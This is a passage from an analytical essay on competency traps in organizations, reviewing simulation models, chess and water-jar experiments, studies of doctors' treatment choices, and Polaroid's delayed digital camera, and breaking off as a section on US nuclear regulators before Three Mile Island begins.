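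Few simulations are checked this thoroughly. *The Practice of Archiving Model Code of Agent-Based Models* (Janssen, 2017) reviewed 2,367 articles about models of this general type and found that about 10 percent made their program available. *Advancing reproducibility and replicability in simulation* (Huang and Cetinkaya, 2026) reports that independent replication is still rare across computer simulation as a whole.

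The rebuilt model also showed that the advantage of slow learning depends on members' initial beliefs. Chanda and colleagues overwrote 15 percent of each member's beliefs with wrong ones, so that about 43 percent were wrong and 28 percent right. Organizations of mostly slow learners then ended up right on about 17 percent of dimensions, compared with about 35 percent for organizations of mostly fast learners. Fast learners began to do better than slow learners once about 10 percent of beliefs had been overwritten.

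The reversal occurs because the code starts empty. Nearly every member therefore has more correct beliefs than the code, and the code's first beliefs are close to a majority vote of the whole organization. If wrong beliefs outnumber correct ones by three to two on every dimension, most of those votes produce a wrong belief. After two periods, the code was wrong on 84 percent of dimensions and right on 7 percent. The longer it then took for everyone to agree, the more correct beliefs the slow learners replaced with the code's wrong ones.

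Chanda and colleagues conclude that organizations short of useful knowledge should concentrate on exploitation. That is a strong conclusion to draw from the result, since even 35 percent is worse than guessing, which would get half the dimensions right. The safer conclusion is that protecting disagreement helps only when some dissenters are right and the organization can identify them. In a separate experiment, the code learned from all members equally, and how fast members learned then made no difference to the code's final knowledge.

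### Experiments and promotions

In March's model, new beliefs enter an organization only with new people. Rodan (2005), in *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, also let existing members experiment by resetting some of their beliefs at random. In a fixed world, a little random experimentation helped, but too much did harm because members discarded correct beliefs. In a changing world, only this kind of experimentation, of the three tested, kept the organization learning. The other two restricted experiments, either to questions on which the organization had no policy or to those on which the member had no opinion. Neither did much good, because both kept members from experimenting with outdated beliefs that everyone felt sure of.

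Rodan's results on turnover are more precise than March's. In a fixed world, the best rate was around 1 percent per period, which in an organization of 50 means one replacement every other period. Compared with no turnover, the best rate raised knowledge by an average of 8 percent in a fixed world and 42 percent in a changing one. Fast socialization was harmful at low turnover, but above about 3 percent per period in a fixed world, or 10 percent in a changing one, organizations that trained recruits quickly knew more than those that trained them slowly. An organization with a steady supply of outsiders can therefore teach them its methods at once with less risk than one whose staff stay for decades.

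March also varied which members could influence the code. When only long-serving members could, regardless of what they knew, the organization learned nothing. In a fixed world, choosing some of the members by seniority did little harm, because longer-serving members usually knew more. In a changing world, learning declined steadily as seniority counted for more. It also declined as the organization gave more weight to past performance, because a good record could reflect knowledge that was no longer true.

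### When exploitation costs something now

All these models assume that exploitation gives better results now and that exploration may give better results later. Fang and Levinthal (2009), in *Near-Term Liability of Exploitation*, found that exploitation can do worse immediately when an organization must take many steps before it learns whether any of them was useful. In drug development, for example, a company may need a decade of research and trials before it earns anything from a new drug.

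Their simulated organization makes ten yes-or-no choices, which gives 1,024 possible combinations. One combination has a payoff of 50, another has a payoff of 10, and the rest have none. The organization changes one choice at a time until it reaches either of the two combinations with a payoff. It then credits the step just before the payoff and, on later attempts, the steps that lead to that one, so it gradually learns which moves are promising.

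After a number of practice attempts, the organization either always makes the move its map rates highest or chooses partly at random, favoring moves with high ratings. In the second case, it would be about seven times as likely to make a move rated 50 as one rated 10.

After 50 practice attempts, organizations that always followed the map reached the larger payoff 73 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for those that strayed from it. After 150 attempts, the gap was about one percentage point, and from about 250 attempts onward, following the map was better.

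An incomplete map often leads to the nearer payoff, but a random step can take the organization to a place where the map leads to the larger one. The advantage of random steps remained when Fang and Levinthal stopped the organization from learning during the final attempt, so it didn't come from gathering information. They warn against reading too much into the result. Following the map did better when the map was good, and did so sooner when each step had a cost. It also always did better than choosing almost purely at random.

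The finding matters for long projects whose managers judge progress by milestones. A team that is very good at reaching its milestones may be heading efficiently toward the smaller payoff without seeing any poor results that would reveal the problem. The finding doesn't apply to the office, which learns how long a task took as soon as the task is finished. It also doesn't contradict Levinthal and Schliesmann's case for cautious exploitation, because every choice in their model brings an immediate success or failure.

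### From the model to real organizations

A simulation can show that a set of assumptions is enough to produce a result. March's model shows that an organization can lose knowledge through learning alone, without laziness, politics or stupidity among its members. It also gives reasons to doubt some sensible-sounding advice, such as training every recruit as fast as possible. It can't show how often real organizations lose knowledge this way, or how much they lose. Rodan ended by calling for empirical tests.

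The model's numbers don't transfer to real organizations. A period has no fixed length, so a turnover of 1 percent per period could mean 1 percent a week or 1 percent a year. Members never learn directly from each other, and disagreement does no harm, whereas in a hospital or a control room it can delay an urgent decision. The most generous assumption is that the organization can always identify the members whose beliefs are more accurate than its code. A real organization has to infer this from records, reputations and confidence, and it will often promote the people who agree with it.

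Kavanagh has a more basic objection. He traces the model to March's experience as a young dean at the University of California, Irvine, in the 1960s, and argues that it "worked to constitute rather than model" organizational learning. On this view, researchers came to see organizations as codes and members because March had described them that way, which would itself be an example of the law of the instrument. Anyone who uses the model to explain a real organization's mistake should therefore be able to show that some members once held the better belief, and that they gave it up or left before anyone who could change the rules learned it from them.

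## Chess players, cancer specialists and cardiologists who prefer the method they know

The models described so far rest on assumptions about how people learn. Since 1942, psychologists have run experiments to test whether practice with one method keeps people from finding a better one. Studies of doctors involve higher stakes but leave more room for other explanations.

### Water jars

The American psychologist Abraham Luchins asked volunteers to measure out amounts of water with three jars. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) describes one problem in which the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. Filling the largest jar, then pouring from it once into the 21-unit jar and twice into the 3-unit jar, leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100 units. Luchins began with five problems that this method solves.

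The recipe still worked on the next two problems, but so did a shorter method. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20, a person can use the recipe (49 − 23 − 3 − 3) or fill the 23-unit jar and pour off 3. More than 80 percent of participants missed the shorter method. Participants then got a problem that only the shorter method solves, such as getting 25 units from jars of 28, 76 and 3. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) report in *Inflexibility of experts* that 64 percent failed it, compared with 5 percent of people who had not done the five introductory problems.

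Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set. It meets all three criteria for a competency trap on a small scale. Participants learned a method by using it, a shorter one was available, and the comparison group shows that practice itself hindered them. Crooks and McNeil, in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, varied the number of introductory problems and found that more practice made performance worse.

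But the mechanism here is closer to Kaplan's law than to what Levitt and March described. Unlike the office staff with their database, Luchins's participants never compared results, because they didn't notice the second method.

### A shorter checkmate

People don't become experts by practising jar problems for a few minutes, so Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet tested strong chess players. They gave the players a position with two ways to force checkmate. One was smothered mate, a five-move sequence with a queen sacrifice that young players learn early. The other took three moves but was less familiar. The researchers asked the players to find the shortest win and think aloud, with no time limit.

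Players who missed the three-move mate then saw the same position with one black bishop on a different square, which ruled out smothered mate but not the shorter mate. A group of weaker players saw only this second version.

| Players | Found the shorter mate with smothered mate available | Found it with smothered mate ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 6 grandmasters | 100% | not needed |
| 6 international masters | 50% | 100% |
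| 11 masters | 18% | 100% |
| 11 candidate masters | 0% | 100% |
| 8 class A players | not tested | 63% |
| 8 class B players | not tested | 13% |
| 8 class C players (average) | not tested | 0% |

Every player noticed smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter solution. The grandmasters found one in a median of 7 seconds, while the players who failed searched for 8 or 9 seconds before giving up, so lack of effort doesn't explain the difference. Twelve other strong players who were shown both solutions badly underestimated the effect. They guessed that 59 percent of candidate masters would find the shorter one.

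Bilalić and colleagues measured the handicap by looking for weaker players who did as well without the familiar mate as stronger players did with it. They estimated it at about three standard deviations of chess skill, a gap that leaves the weaker player almost no chance of winning a game. The first experiment supports this estimate only roughly, because half of the international masters is just three people. Where both groups scored 0 percent, the comparison shows only that each found its version of the problem too hard. Both mates also win the game, so missing the shorter one would not change a player's result in a tournament.

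The second experiment avoided these problems by using the more natural instruction to find the best move, in positions where the familiar move was worse than the alternative. Across four positions, grandmasters and international masters answered correctly 92 percent of the time, masters 69 percent and candidate masters 35 percent. Players three standard deviations weaker than each of these groups scored 91, 66 and 47 percent, respectively, when the familiar move was unavailable.

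### Where the players looked

In *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008), the same three researchers tracked the eye movements of candidate masters working on the checkmate problem. Some squares matter only for smothered mate and others only for the shorter solution, so the time a player spends looking at each suggests what the player is considering. When both solutions were available, players said they were looking for a shorter one, but their eyes kept returning to the smothered-mate squares, and none of them found the shorter mate. In the version without smothered mate, players at first looked equally at relevant and irrelevant squares, then concentrated on the relevant ones shortly before announcing the answer.

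The familiar idea kept interfering even after it had stopped working. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, report that players who had already struggled with the two-solution version took 78 seconds to solve the one-solution version, while equally strong players who had never seen the two-solution version took 37 seconds.

A familiar move is most distracting when it is fairly good. In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) tested 17 experts and 17 novices. Eight experts and eight novices chose the familiar move when it was sound but second-best, but no expert chose it when it was a blunder. This fits Levitt and March's point that people have no reason to search for alternatives when a routine meets its target. But experts don't always notice that a familiar move is bad. In one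 position from the earlier study, the familiar move led to a forced loss, and three of the 12 grandmasters and international masters still failed to find the better one.

People can also keep rejecting an idea after their good reason for rejecting it no longer applies. In their third experiment, Bilalić and colleagues recruited 12 chess players who specialized in a particular line of play. A standard plan worked in the first position but failed in the second because a bishop stood on a different square. In the third, the bishop was still on that square, but other changes made the plan work again. Four of the five grandmasters found it, and none of the other seven players did. Most had considered the plan and dismissed it.

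### Does more skill help?

The best players were the least likely to get stuck, and Bilalić and colleagues conclude that more expertise is the way to avoid inflexibility. But the experiments compared different people at one point in their careers, so they can't show that further training would have freed the candidate masters. The researchers think grandmasters have stored rare patterns well enough to recall them even when a common one is in view. Grandmasters have also practiced the alternatives. Carrying out the same inspection ten thousand times doesn't give an agency that practice with other methods.

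The chess studies give strong evidence on the third test, since moving one piece removed the familiar solution and made the better one easy to find. The second experiment also passes the second test, because the alternative was a better move. The evidence on the first test is indirect, because the researchers relied on strong players already knowing the familiar patterns and didn't measure how much each player had practiced them.

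### Surgery or radiation

A man whose prostate cancer hasn't spread can have a urologist remove the prostate or a radiation oncologist treat it with radiation. *Comparison of recommendations by urologists and radiation oncologists* (Fowler and colleagues, 2000) reports a 1998 mail survey of random samples of both specialties in the United States. Answers came from 504 urologists (a 64 percent response rate) and 559 radiation oncologists (76 percent).

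For a man with a moderately differentiated tumor (the middle range of severity) and more than ten years to live, 93 percent of urologists preferred surgery. Among radiation oncologists, 72 percent considered surgery and external radiation equivalent, so at most 28 percent could have thought radiation better. For most other combinations of tumor grade and blood-test result, each specialty was significantly more likely to recommend its own treatment than the other's. Fowler and colleagues concluded that specialists "overwhelmingly recommend the therapy that they themselves deliver," but in the first case this was much truer of urologists than of radiation oncologists.

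Specialists' treatment choices in clinics could differ simply because each specialty sees the patients who suit its treatment, but that can't explain their different answers to the same hypothetical cases. Medical Xpress (2010) reported a study of Medicare patients, mostly older Americans with public insurance, in which the treatment a man received was related to which specialists he had seen. Commenting on that study, the medical bulletin Prescrire noted that urologists' decisions to refer depended more on personal views and the distance to a radiation center than on the patient's condition.

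A later comparison avoided the problem by looking at what urologists and radiation oncologists recommended for the same 108 men. Angela Fagerlin, one of the researchers, discussed it with Clarke (2023) in *Urologists and radiation oncologists often differ in prostate cancer treatment recommendations*. The specialists agreed in only 33 cases. When they disagreed, the urologists more often recommended surgery, while the radiation oncologists tended to call the two treatments equally appropriate, much as they had in 1998.

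Payment is harder to rule out, because American specialists can earn more by performing a treatment than by referring the patient elsewhere, and neither comparison separates the effect of income from that of belief in the treatment. But income alone doesn't easily explain why the radiation oncologists were more even-handed, since they can also earn money from the treatment they provide.

Specialists may be right to prefer the treatment they do best, but their lack of skill with another treatment is not evidence of which is better. A surgeon with no training in radiation would be wrong to attempt it, but can refer the patient to a colleague who has practiced it for years. In the office, by contrast, switching to the database meant that beginners would do the work.

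The survey doesn't establish any of the three conditions for a competency trap. It compared specialties without showing that preferences grew with practice, and the difference could date from training or from the choice of specialty. It didn't measure how patients fared, and if most radiation oncologists were right that the treatments were equivalent, the urologists weren't missing a better one. It also didn't separate the influence of skill from that of payment. It shows a preference for a familiar tool, but it is weak evidence even for Kaplan's law, because the doctors were responding to a problem already formulated in the questionnaire.

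### Cardiologists after a safety warning

Cardiologists use stents, small mesh tubes, to keep a cleared artery open. In 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a type that slowly releases a drug to prevent new blockages. These drug-eluting stents soon replaced bare-metal ones in as much as 90 percent of the market. After reports of harm, the FDA reviewed them in 2006, found greater risks in patients treated outside the approved uses, and recommended that doctors use them less. Their share fell to about 60 percent within months.

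In *Maintaining Beliefs in the Face of Negative News*, Staats, Kc and Gino (2018) asked whether experience affected how cardiologists responded to the warning. They studied 146,998 procedures that 399 Pennsylvania cardiologists performed between 2003 and 2008, and measured experience by the volume of procedures. According to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Resisting change in the face of negative news?*, an account from Staats's university, each additional standard deviation of experience made a cardiologist 6.3 percent more likely to use a drug-eluting stent before the warning and 2.8 percent more likely afterward. Each standard deviation of experience among colleagues at the same hospital also raised the odds by 2.6 percent after the warning.

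The researchers interpret this as experienced doctors holding on to their beliefs, but the gap between more and less experienced cardiologists shrank by more than half. Suppose the published percentages are relative differences and the average cardiologist's use fell from 90 to 60 percent. Use by a colleague with one standard deviation more experience would then have fallen from about 96 percent to about 62, a slightly larger drop. On that reading, the experienced doctors kept some of their existing preference but responded to the warning at least as strongly as others did.

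It is also doubtful that skill was holding them back. Avdic, von Hinke and colleagues (2024), in *Do responses to news matter?*, point out that cardiologists implant both kinds of stent in essentially the same way. Someone returning to bare-metal stents would have no new technique to learn, and the longest-serving doctors had used them for years before 2003. By the equal-practice test, then, this looks more like a persistent belief than a competency trap. (Levitt and March do count beliefs as routines, but practice would still have to make this one pay better.)

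The researchers tried to isolate the effect of confidence in two laboratory studies. Participants took an easy or a hard quiz, which made them feel more or less expert, and then decided whether to put more money into an investment that had done badly. Those who felt more expert were more likely to do so. These studies are weak evidence. On Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers record who handled the data in papers they wrote with Gino, both co-authors state that they never had the raw data for either laboratory study. Staats adds that Gino ran and analyzed both but had no part in the field study.

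### When a slow response is the right one

The second test requires a better alternative, and bare-metal stents weren't better for everyone. An FDA advisory panel concluded that drug-eluting stents probably did not increase the risk of death or heart attack when used as approved, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *FDA advisory panel weighs safety of drug-eluting stents* (2007). Later reviews reaffirmed that drug-eluting stents were better for some patients. A cardiologist who kept using them could have been stubborn or choosing the right patients, and we can't tell which from a count of stents.

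Avdic and colleagues did look at how patients fared, using Swedish records from 2002 to 2011. Cardiologists differed widely in how quickly they took up the new stents after the good news of 2002. Patients of the slower ones had fewer serious complications, partly because those doctors were better at deciding who should get the new stent. Payment per procedure and the matching of patients to doctors are unlikely to explain these results, because Swedish hospital doctors earn a salary and patients generally get whichever cardiologist is on duty. The Pennsylvania study looked at responses to bad news, so the Swedish results don't contradict it, but they do show that a slow response isn't necessarily a failure to learn.

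Heart treatment in Florida offers a clearer example of an alternative that may be better than the familiar method. In January 2006, two American heart associations recommended that doctors treat most patients with milder stable heart disease with drugs, which are cheaper and less invasive than stents. *Physician Heal Thyself?*, by Greenwood, Agarwal and colleagues, tracks doctors' decisions in hospital records from 2001 to 2010. Doctors changed their practice slowly, and those who treated a wide mix of mild and severe cases were worse at identifying the patients who still needed a stent. Recent recertification and knowledge of the specific task reduced resistance to change more than a good medical school or long service did.

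Greenwood and colleagues call the slow adjustment a competency trap. Their evidence meets the second test better than the Pennsylvania study does, but it is unclear whether it meets the third. In the United States, a doctor who stops placing stents may lose income, which would be a reason to change slowly even for a doctor equally skilled at both treatments. Their finding about expertise resembles the chess result, since current and specific knowledge helped more than years in the job.

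### From one expert to an organization

Evidence about individuals can't establish that an organization is in a competency trap, because an organization can be more or less rigid than its members. A hospital can send the same scan to a surgeon and a radiation oncologist, and a disagreement between them will expose an option that either might have overlooked. But as March's simulation showed, an organization can be more rigid than its members if those who see the better answer leave or conform before the rules change.

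Some of the medical evidence suggests that doctors' habits depend as much on where they work as on the doctors themselves. Avdic and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Molitor, which found that cardiologists who moved to another region largely adopted the treatment style of their new surroundings. Swedish cardiologists also became more alike in how they practised, and their patients did better, after national guidelines in late 2007 set out when to use each type of stent.

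Eye tracking showed that the chess players kept studying the solution they had while sincerely reporting that they were searching for alternatives. Managers who say they considered other approaches may be just as sincere, so an investigator should ask what they actually tried, how long they spent on it, and whether anyone involved already knew how to do it.

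## Polaroid, digital photography and separate units for new work

Polaroid, the American company that invented instant photography, had a working prototype of a digital camera by 1993 but did not sell one until 1996. It filed for bankruptcy in 2001. In the competency trap that Levitt and March described, an organization gets too little practice with the better routine. Polaroid differed in that it funded years of practice with digital photography but made little use of the skill its engineers gained.

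In *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*, Tripsas and Gavetti (2000) reconstructed how this happened. They published it the year before Polaroid's bankruptcy, so they wrote without knowing the company would collapse, although it had already lost a lot of money on digital imaging.

### How Polaroid made its money

From the late 1940s to the late 1970s, Polaroid's sales grew by 23 percent a year and its profits by 17 percent, according to *Polaroid*, Davies's lecture slides from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which draw on the case study. Two routines produced this growth. The first was long, expensive research. Polaroid spent eight and a half years and $500 million on the SX-70, a folding camera launched in 1972. Its founder, Edwin Land, wanted inventors to make things that people didn't know they wanted, so the company saw little need to consult customers.

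The second routine was to sell cameras at or below cost and earn the profit on film, as razor makers do with blades. Davies quotes a manager from the study as saying that in photography "all the money is in the software," meaning the film.

Both routines had begun to falter before digital cameras arrived. Polavision, an instant movie system introduced in 1977, lost out to video, and Polaroid wrote off $68 million. Sales of instant cameras peaked in 1978 and then fell as customers turned to affordable 35-millimeter cameras, according to *Epilogue*, an account of the company's later years.

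### A camera that stayed in the laboratory

Polaroid anticipated digital photography. In 1980 it applied for patents on an electronic camera with a screen on the back that let the user view a picture before deciding whether to print it. In 1981 it set up a research unit for electronic imaging. In 1984 it commissioned a 63-page report, which predicted that amateurs would process their pictures electronically, view them on television and print them only if they wished. Buse describes all three in *How Polaroid's deep faith in research helped lead to its downfall*.

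The company acted on the forecast by opening a microelectronics laboratory in 1986, and by 1989 more than 40 percent of its research and development spending went to digital imaging. At the 1988 shareholders' meeting, it demonstrated an electronic camera that stored pictures on magnetic tape, according to Digitalkameramuseum's *Polaroid 8801*.

Gavetti later retold the story in Tuck School of Business' *The Business Case For An Open Mind*. In the mid-1980s, the digital group tried to build a camera that also printed its pictures on the spot. Neither the image sensors nor the printers were good enough, so the group dropped the printer and focused on the camera. By 1993 it had a consumer prototype that recorded about a million pixels per picture, arguably the first of its kind. (A collectors' site, Digitalkameramuseum's *Polaroid PDC-2000*, dates the prototype to 1992.) The group thought digital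 cameras were the future of photography. Senior managers objected that such a camera would sell no film, and won. The group had to turn to a digital X-ray machine, which flopped.

Polaroid finally announced its digital camera, the PDC-2000, in March 1996, when more than forty other firms were already selling digital cameras. The PDC-2000 cost roughly $3,000 to $5,000.

Polaroid's failure can be measured against its own forecast. In 1993, its director of corporate communications told The Christian Science Monitor that photography made up 95 percent of the business and would fall to not much more than 50 percent within a decade (*Polaroid Waits for Research Payoff*). In 1997, established products still brought in over 90 percent of revenue, and digital imaging had lost between $120 million and $130 million.

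### When refusing to sell a camera makes sense

The managers had a financial reason to prefer film. Suppose the owner of an instant camera buys ten packs of film a year for five years, and Polaroid earns $5 on each pack, for a total of $250. If the same person buys a digital camera instead, Polaroid earns $75 once.

Polaroid therefore loses $175 when it sells the digital camera to someone who would have stayed with film, and gains $75 when the buyer would otherwise have bought a rival's digital camera. It gains overall only if more than 70 percent of the new camera's buyers would have given up film anyway.

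With these invented numbers, a firm that expected half of the buyers to leave would be right to keep the camera in the laboratory, however good it was at making digital cameras. This is the economists' explanation of why established firms hold back, and it fails the equal-practice test for a competency trap. The explanation gets weaker as rivals enter, because once nearly every buyer can switch to one of them, holding back loses money even by the firm's own accounts. The belief that all the money is in film doesn't include an estimate of how many customers will leave, so managers who rely on it can't tell when holding back has started to lose money.

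Other explanations compete with this one. Sarah Kaplan and Rebecca Henderson, who reviewed the research on established firms and new technology, list the fear of undercutting one's own products alongside senior managers' mistaken beliefs, the influence of current customers, rigid routines and other causes. They call these hypotheses plausible but often conflicting. Buse adds one specific to Polaroid. Its laboratories were dissatisfied with the resolution of digital pictures, and the company was sensitive about picture quality because many photographers looked down on its film. If so, Polaroid was comparing an immature technology with one it had refined for forty years, which is the mistake the office manager made in ending the database trial.

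### What Polaroid had and hadn't practiced

Polaroid passes the first of the three tests for a competency trap, because its skill with instant film plainly grew through decades of use. The third test is whether the skill itself kept the organization from trying the alternative, and the result differs for each part of the company. In the laboratory, Polaroid's skill in chemistry didn't prevent it from hiring electronics engineers, funding them or letting them succeed.

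The case for a trap is stronger in product development and sales. Polaroid sold cameras at or below cost, so it never had to learn how to make a profit on one. It also had little practice at bringing out products quickly. It unveiled Helios, a medical imager, in 1989 but didn't begin shipping it until 1993, and Diagnostic Imaging suggested that the long introduction may have raised the unit's costs. Polaroid's chairman, Mac Booth, seems to have seen the problem. When the Captiva instant camera came out in the United States in 1993, after years of development, he announced that it would be the last of its kind, meaning that Polaroid would no longer commit a huge budget and unlimited time to a single camera.

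In *Unbundling the structure of inertia*, Gilbert (2005) studied how newspapers responded to digital media. He distinguished the failure to change what an organization invests in from the failure to change the processes that use the investment. He found that a strong sense of threat reduced the first failure but made the second worse. Polaroid changed its investments early but kept the process by which managers decided whether an invention was worth selling.

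Polaroid's own documents also provide good evidence for Kaplan's law of the instrument. The 1984 report had called printed pictures optional, but in a company flow chart from 1985, which Buse reproduces, every kind of imaging leads to a single box with the words "Instant Hard Copy." A 1991 sheet for shareholders again started from a Polaroid print, which a scanner would convert into data, as Buse recounts in *Polaroid into digital*. The next chief executive, Gary DiCamillo, presented two digital printing technologies as a dramatic shift from film, but the plan still promised margins of 40 to 60 percent on consumables, according to WhatTheyThink's *Polaroid Announces Revolutionary Digital Printing Technologies*. For more than a decade, Polaroid described digital photography as a problem of printing pictures, which it knew how to charge for.

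The second test, whether a better alternative existed, is the hardest to settle. An earlier digital camera might have made Polaroid a leader in a new industry, or one more firm in a crowded market with thin profits. It would not by itself have paid off the company's long-term debt, which was nearly $1 billion when Polaroid filed for bankruptcy, according to Boston Magazine's *Losing Focus* (2006). Tripsas and Gavetti make a strong case that senior managers' beliefs delayed the camera, but the case that the delay destroyed the company is weaker.

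### Counting patents in photography and paint

A single company can't show whether refining old methods generally crowds out new ones. In *Process management and technological innovation* (2002), Benner and Michael Tushman looked for this pattern in the photography and paint industries from 1980 to 1999. They chose photography because its technology was changing fast, and paint because its firms competed mainly on cost.

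They measured attention to existing routines by counting certifications under ISO 9000, an international quality standard introduced in 1987. To earn one, a firm writes down how it does its work, and an outside body checks that staff follow the written procedure. This usually makes results more consistent, as practice did in March's model of competing organizations. It also discourages departures from the procedure, including those that might have turned out better.

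They measured exploration by the share of each patent's prior knowledge that the firm had already used in its earlier patents. If a patent drew on ten pieces of prior knowledge and the firm had used four of them before, it would count as 40 percent familiar. A patent at 0 percent draws only on knowledge new to the firm, and one at 100 percent is refinement.

Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, summarized the results. In photography, firms with more certifications had significantly fewer patents based entirely on new knowledge. "Significantly" here means that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, not that it was necessarily large. Patents that were up to nearly 40 percent familiar also gave way to patents that were at least 80 percent familiar. The paint firms showed the same pattern, but less strongly.

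Nobody assigned the certifications at random, a weakness the study shares with most research of this kind. A firm that has decided to compete on cost may seek certification and cut back on speculative research for the same reason. Certification is also partly an instruction from managers or customers to follow a procedure, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of skill. The decline may have done little harm in paint, where firms had less to gain from unfamiliar technology.

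Benner's follow-up, *Dynamic or static capabilities*, looked at new products instead of patents, which brought it closer to the outcome that matters. During photography's decade-long shift from film to digital, greater use of process management weakened firms' response, and the effects differed between established firms and newcomers. Not everyone accepts the general conclusion. *Process Institutionalization Crowds* cites some researchers who think adopting ISO 9000 makes firms rigid and others who regard it as a form of learning that makes them more adaptable.

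The patent measure would also have failed to show what went wrong at Polaroid. A camera company that patents electronic sensors is drawing on knowledge new to it, so by that measure Polaroid would have looked like an explorer just when its managers were keeping the results off the market. Benner also warned that a firm that manages its patenting by numbers may get more patents, each of them less important.

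### A separate unit with a shared boss

The standard remedy is to put new work in a separate unit. Benner and Tushman (2003) argued in *Exploitation, Exploration, and Process Management* that process management helps organizations in stable conditions but is inconsistent with all but incremental innovation, so managers should keep it away from exploratory work. Researchers call a firm ambidextrous if it can do both incremental and exploratory work at once. In the usual design, the new unit has its own staff, procedures and targets, and its only link to the old business is a shared group of senior managers, who oversee both and can move money, customers and knowledge between them.

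The design addresses several of the mechanisms behind a competency trap. In the office with the spreadsheet, two people could take over one client's accounts, use only the database, and be judged on how fast they improved. They would get uninterrupted practice, and a bad first month wouldn't end the trial. But separation doesn't help if the manager still compares their minutes per task with everyone else's. By the earlier arithmetic, a unit doing less than about a third of the work would look worse throughout the trial.

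Charles O'Reilly and Michael Tushman provided the best-known evidence in *The Ambidextrous Organization* (2004). They compared 35 attempts to launch breakthrough products or services under four types of structure:

| Where the new work was done | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Inside the existing departments | about a quarter |
| In teams drawn from several departments, within the organization but outside its management hierarchy | none |
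| In separate teams without support from the existing hierarchy | none |
| In separate units that reported to the same senior managers as the old business | more than 90 percent |

These differences are very large, but each structure had fewer than nine attempts on average, and the researchers classified the attempts after the outcomes were known. Hindsight matters most for the last two rows, which differ mainly in whether senior managers were involved. Managers tend to take an interest in projects that are going well and neglect those that are failing, so a separate unit that began with full support and then struggled could easily look, years later, like one that never had any.

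Larger bodies of evidence support more modest conclusions. In a 2013 meta-analysis, *Organizational Ambidexterity and Performance*, Paulina Junni and colleagues found that firms that both explore and exploit tend to perform better, though the strength of the link depended on the industry and on how researchers measured it. Many of the studies in this field rely on managers' own ratings of their firms, and managers of a thriving company may remember more exploring than they did. Firms can also do both kinds of work without a separate unit, so the result provides little evidence about whether separation is the best approach.

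Polaroid and Kodak are awkward cases for the remedy because both set up separate units for new work and still failed. Polaroid had a special unit for electronic imaging from 1981. It made medical imaging a separate operating group in late 1989 (Diagnostic Imaging's *Polaroid forms unit to sell imager*, 1990), and in 1996 it split the whole company into three, with one part for new businesses (Los Angeles Times' *Polaroid to Split Into Three; Seven Officers Will Depart*). Kodak, its larger rival, had standalone digital units from the 1980s. Most accounts blame Kodak's failure on inertia, but Vinokurova (2023), in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, found limited evidence of inertia.

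Defenders of separate units can reply that Polaroid had the separation without the support. That is probably true, but the support has to come from senior managers, who usually rose by running the old business. Separation can give a new skill room to grow, but it can't make those managers believe what the new unit tells them. The remedies in March's simulation, bringing in outsiders and training them slowly, have the same limit if the newcomers' knowledge never reaches the people who set the rules.

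### Exploration from whose point of view?

Calling the digital group's work exploration may be misleading. Adner and Levinthal (2008), in *Doing Versus Seeing*, argue that people who seem to be exploring are rarely searching at random. 3M, for example, became famous for letting its scientists spend 15 percent of their time as they pleased. The scientists used that time to work on particular puzzles, test hunches and try to make progress by some standard that mattered to them. From their own point of view, they were exploiting what they knew. Their work looked like exploration to colleagues because the firm didn't yet recognize that standard.

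Adner and Levinthal therefore ask two separate questions about an activity, how far it departs from existing routines and whether it should be judged by a new measure of performance. Makers of computer disk drives had already developed smaller drives, so the routines existed. But they judged drives by capacity and speed, on which the small ones did badly, and overlooked portability and low energy use. The office's database is the reverse case, because the staff don't know how to use it but everyone agrees that minutes per task is the right measure.

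Practice would improve the database's figures, but it would not have helped the disk-drive makers, who needed someone to change the criteria for a good drive. By 1993, Polaroid's situation was closer to theirs. Its engineers had learned the method, but their camera was still judged by film sales, and it generated none.

This shifts attention from how many experiments an organization runs to how it chooses among them. Adner and Levinthal imagine a garden in which a thousand flowers bloom and the gardener then digs up all but one variety, so planting more seeds would not help. People whose work doesn't fit the accepted measure can hide the project, which works until it needs a lot of money, or present it as a contribution to the existing strategy. Engineers at the chipmaker Intel got resources for a new type of processor by describing it as an accessory to the current type, though they meant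 it as a replacement. A third option is to let customers decide, by selling the product through a separate venture and judging it on the money it earns.

An organization can't accept every measure that its staff propose. Some lead to nothing useful, and Adner and Levinthal warn that people can keep only a few in mind at once, so each new one takes attention from the rest and makes it harder to coordinate. Physicists in the 1940s had good reasons to study the magnetic resonance of atoms, but a hospital that had paid for the work would have waited decades for a scanner.

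Their argument stretches the word "exploitation" a long way. If all purposeful work counts as exploitation by some standard, the term no longer separates a team that is good at its task from one that is struggling to learn it, which is the difference the learning curve measures. It seems better to keep March's distinction and ask whose knowledge is meant. Polaroid was exploring when it set up its digital group, even where it did so by employing engineers who had done similar work for years.

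An observer can find out which situation applies by asking both the new unit's staff and those who control its budget what they would count as a good year. If the answers match, the unit is probably pursuing a familiar goal by new means, and its early results should improve with practice. If they differ, the unit may be doing excellent work that its superiors can't recognize as progress. Asking what the staff did in their previous jobs also helps, because a new team may be using methods its members already know. The same questions apply to teams in public bodies, including the alignment teams at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

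Polaroid was generous with budgets and headcounts, so neither would have revealed the problem there. A decision that changed because of what the new unit had learned would be better evidence. When Polaroid's digital group produced a working consumer camera, its superiors gave it a different product to work on.

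## American nuclear regulators before Three Mile Island

Polaroid's managers could see rival cameras in the shops, but a safety regulator gets much less feedback because the accident it exists to prevent may not happen for decades. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and from 1975 its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), spent more than ten years becoming expert in one accident that had never happened, the sudden break of a reactor's largest cooling pipe. In March 1979, a valve stuck open at unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, causing a small leak. The operators misread it, and about half of the reactor core melted.

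### Large breaks and small leaks

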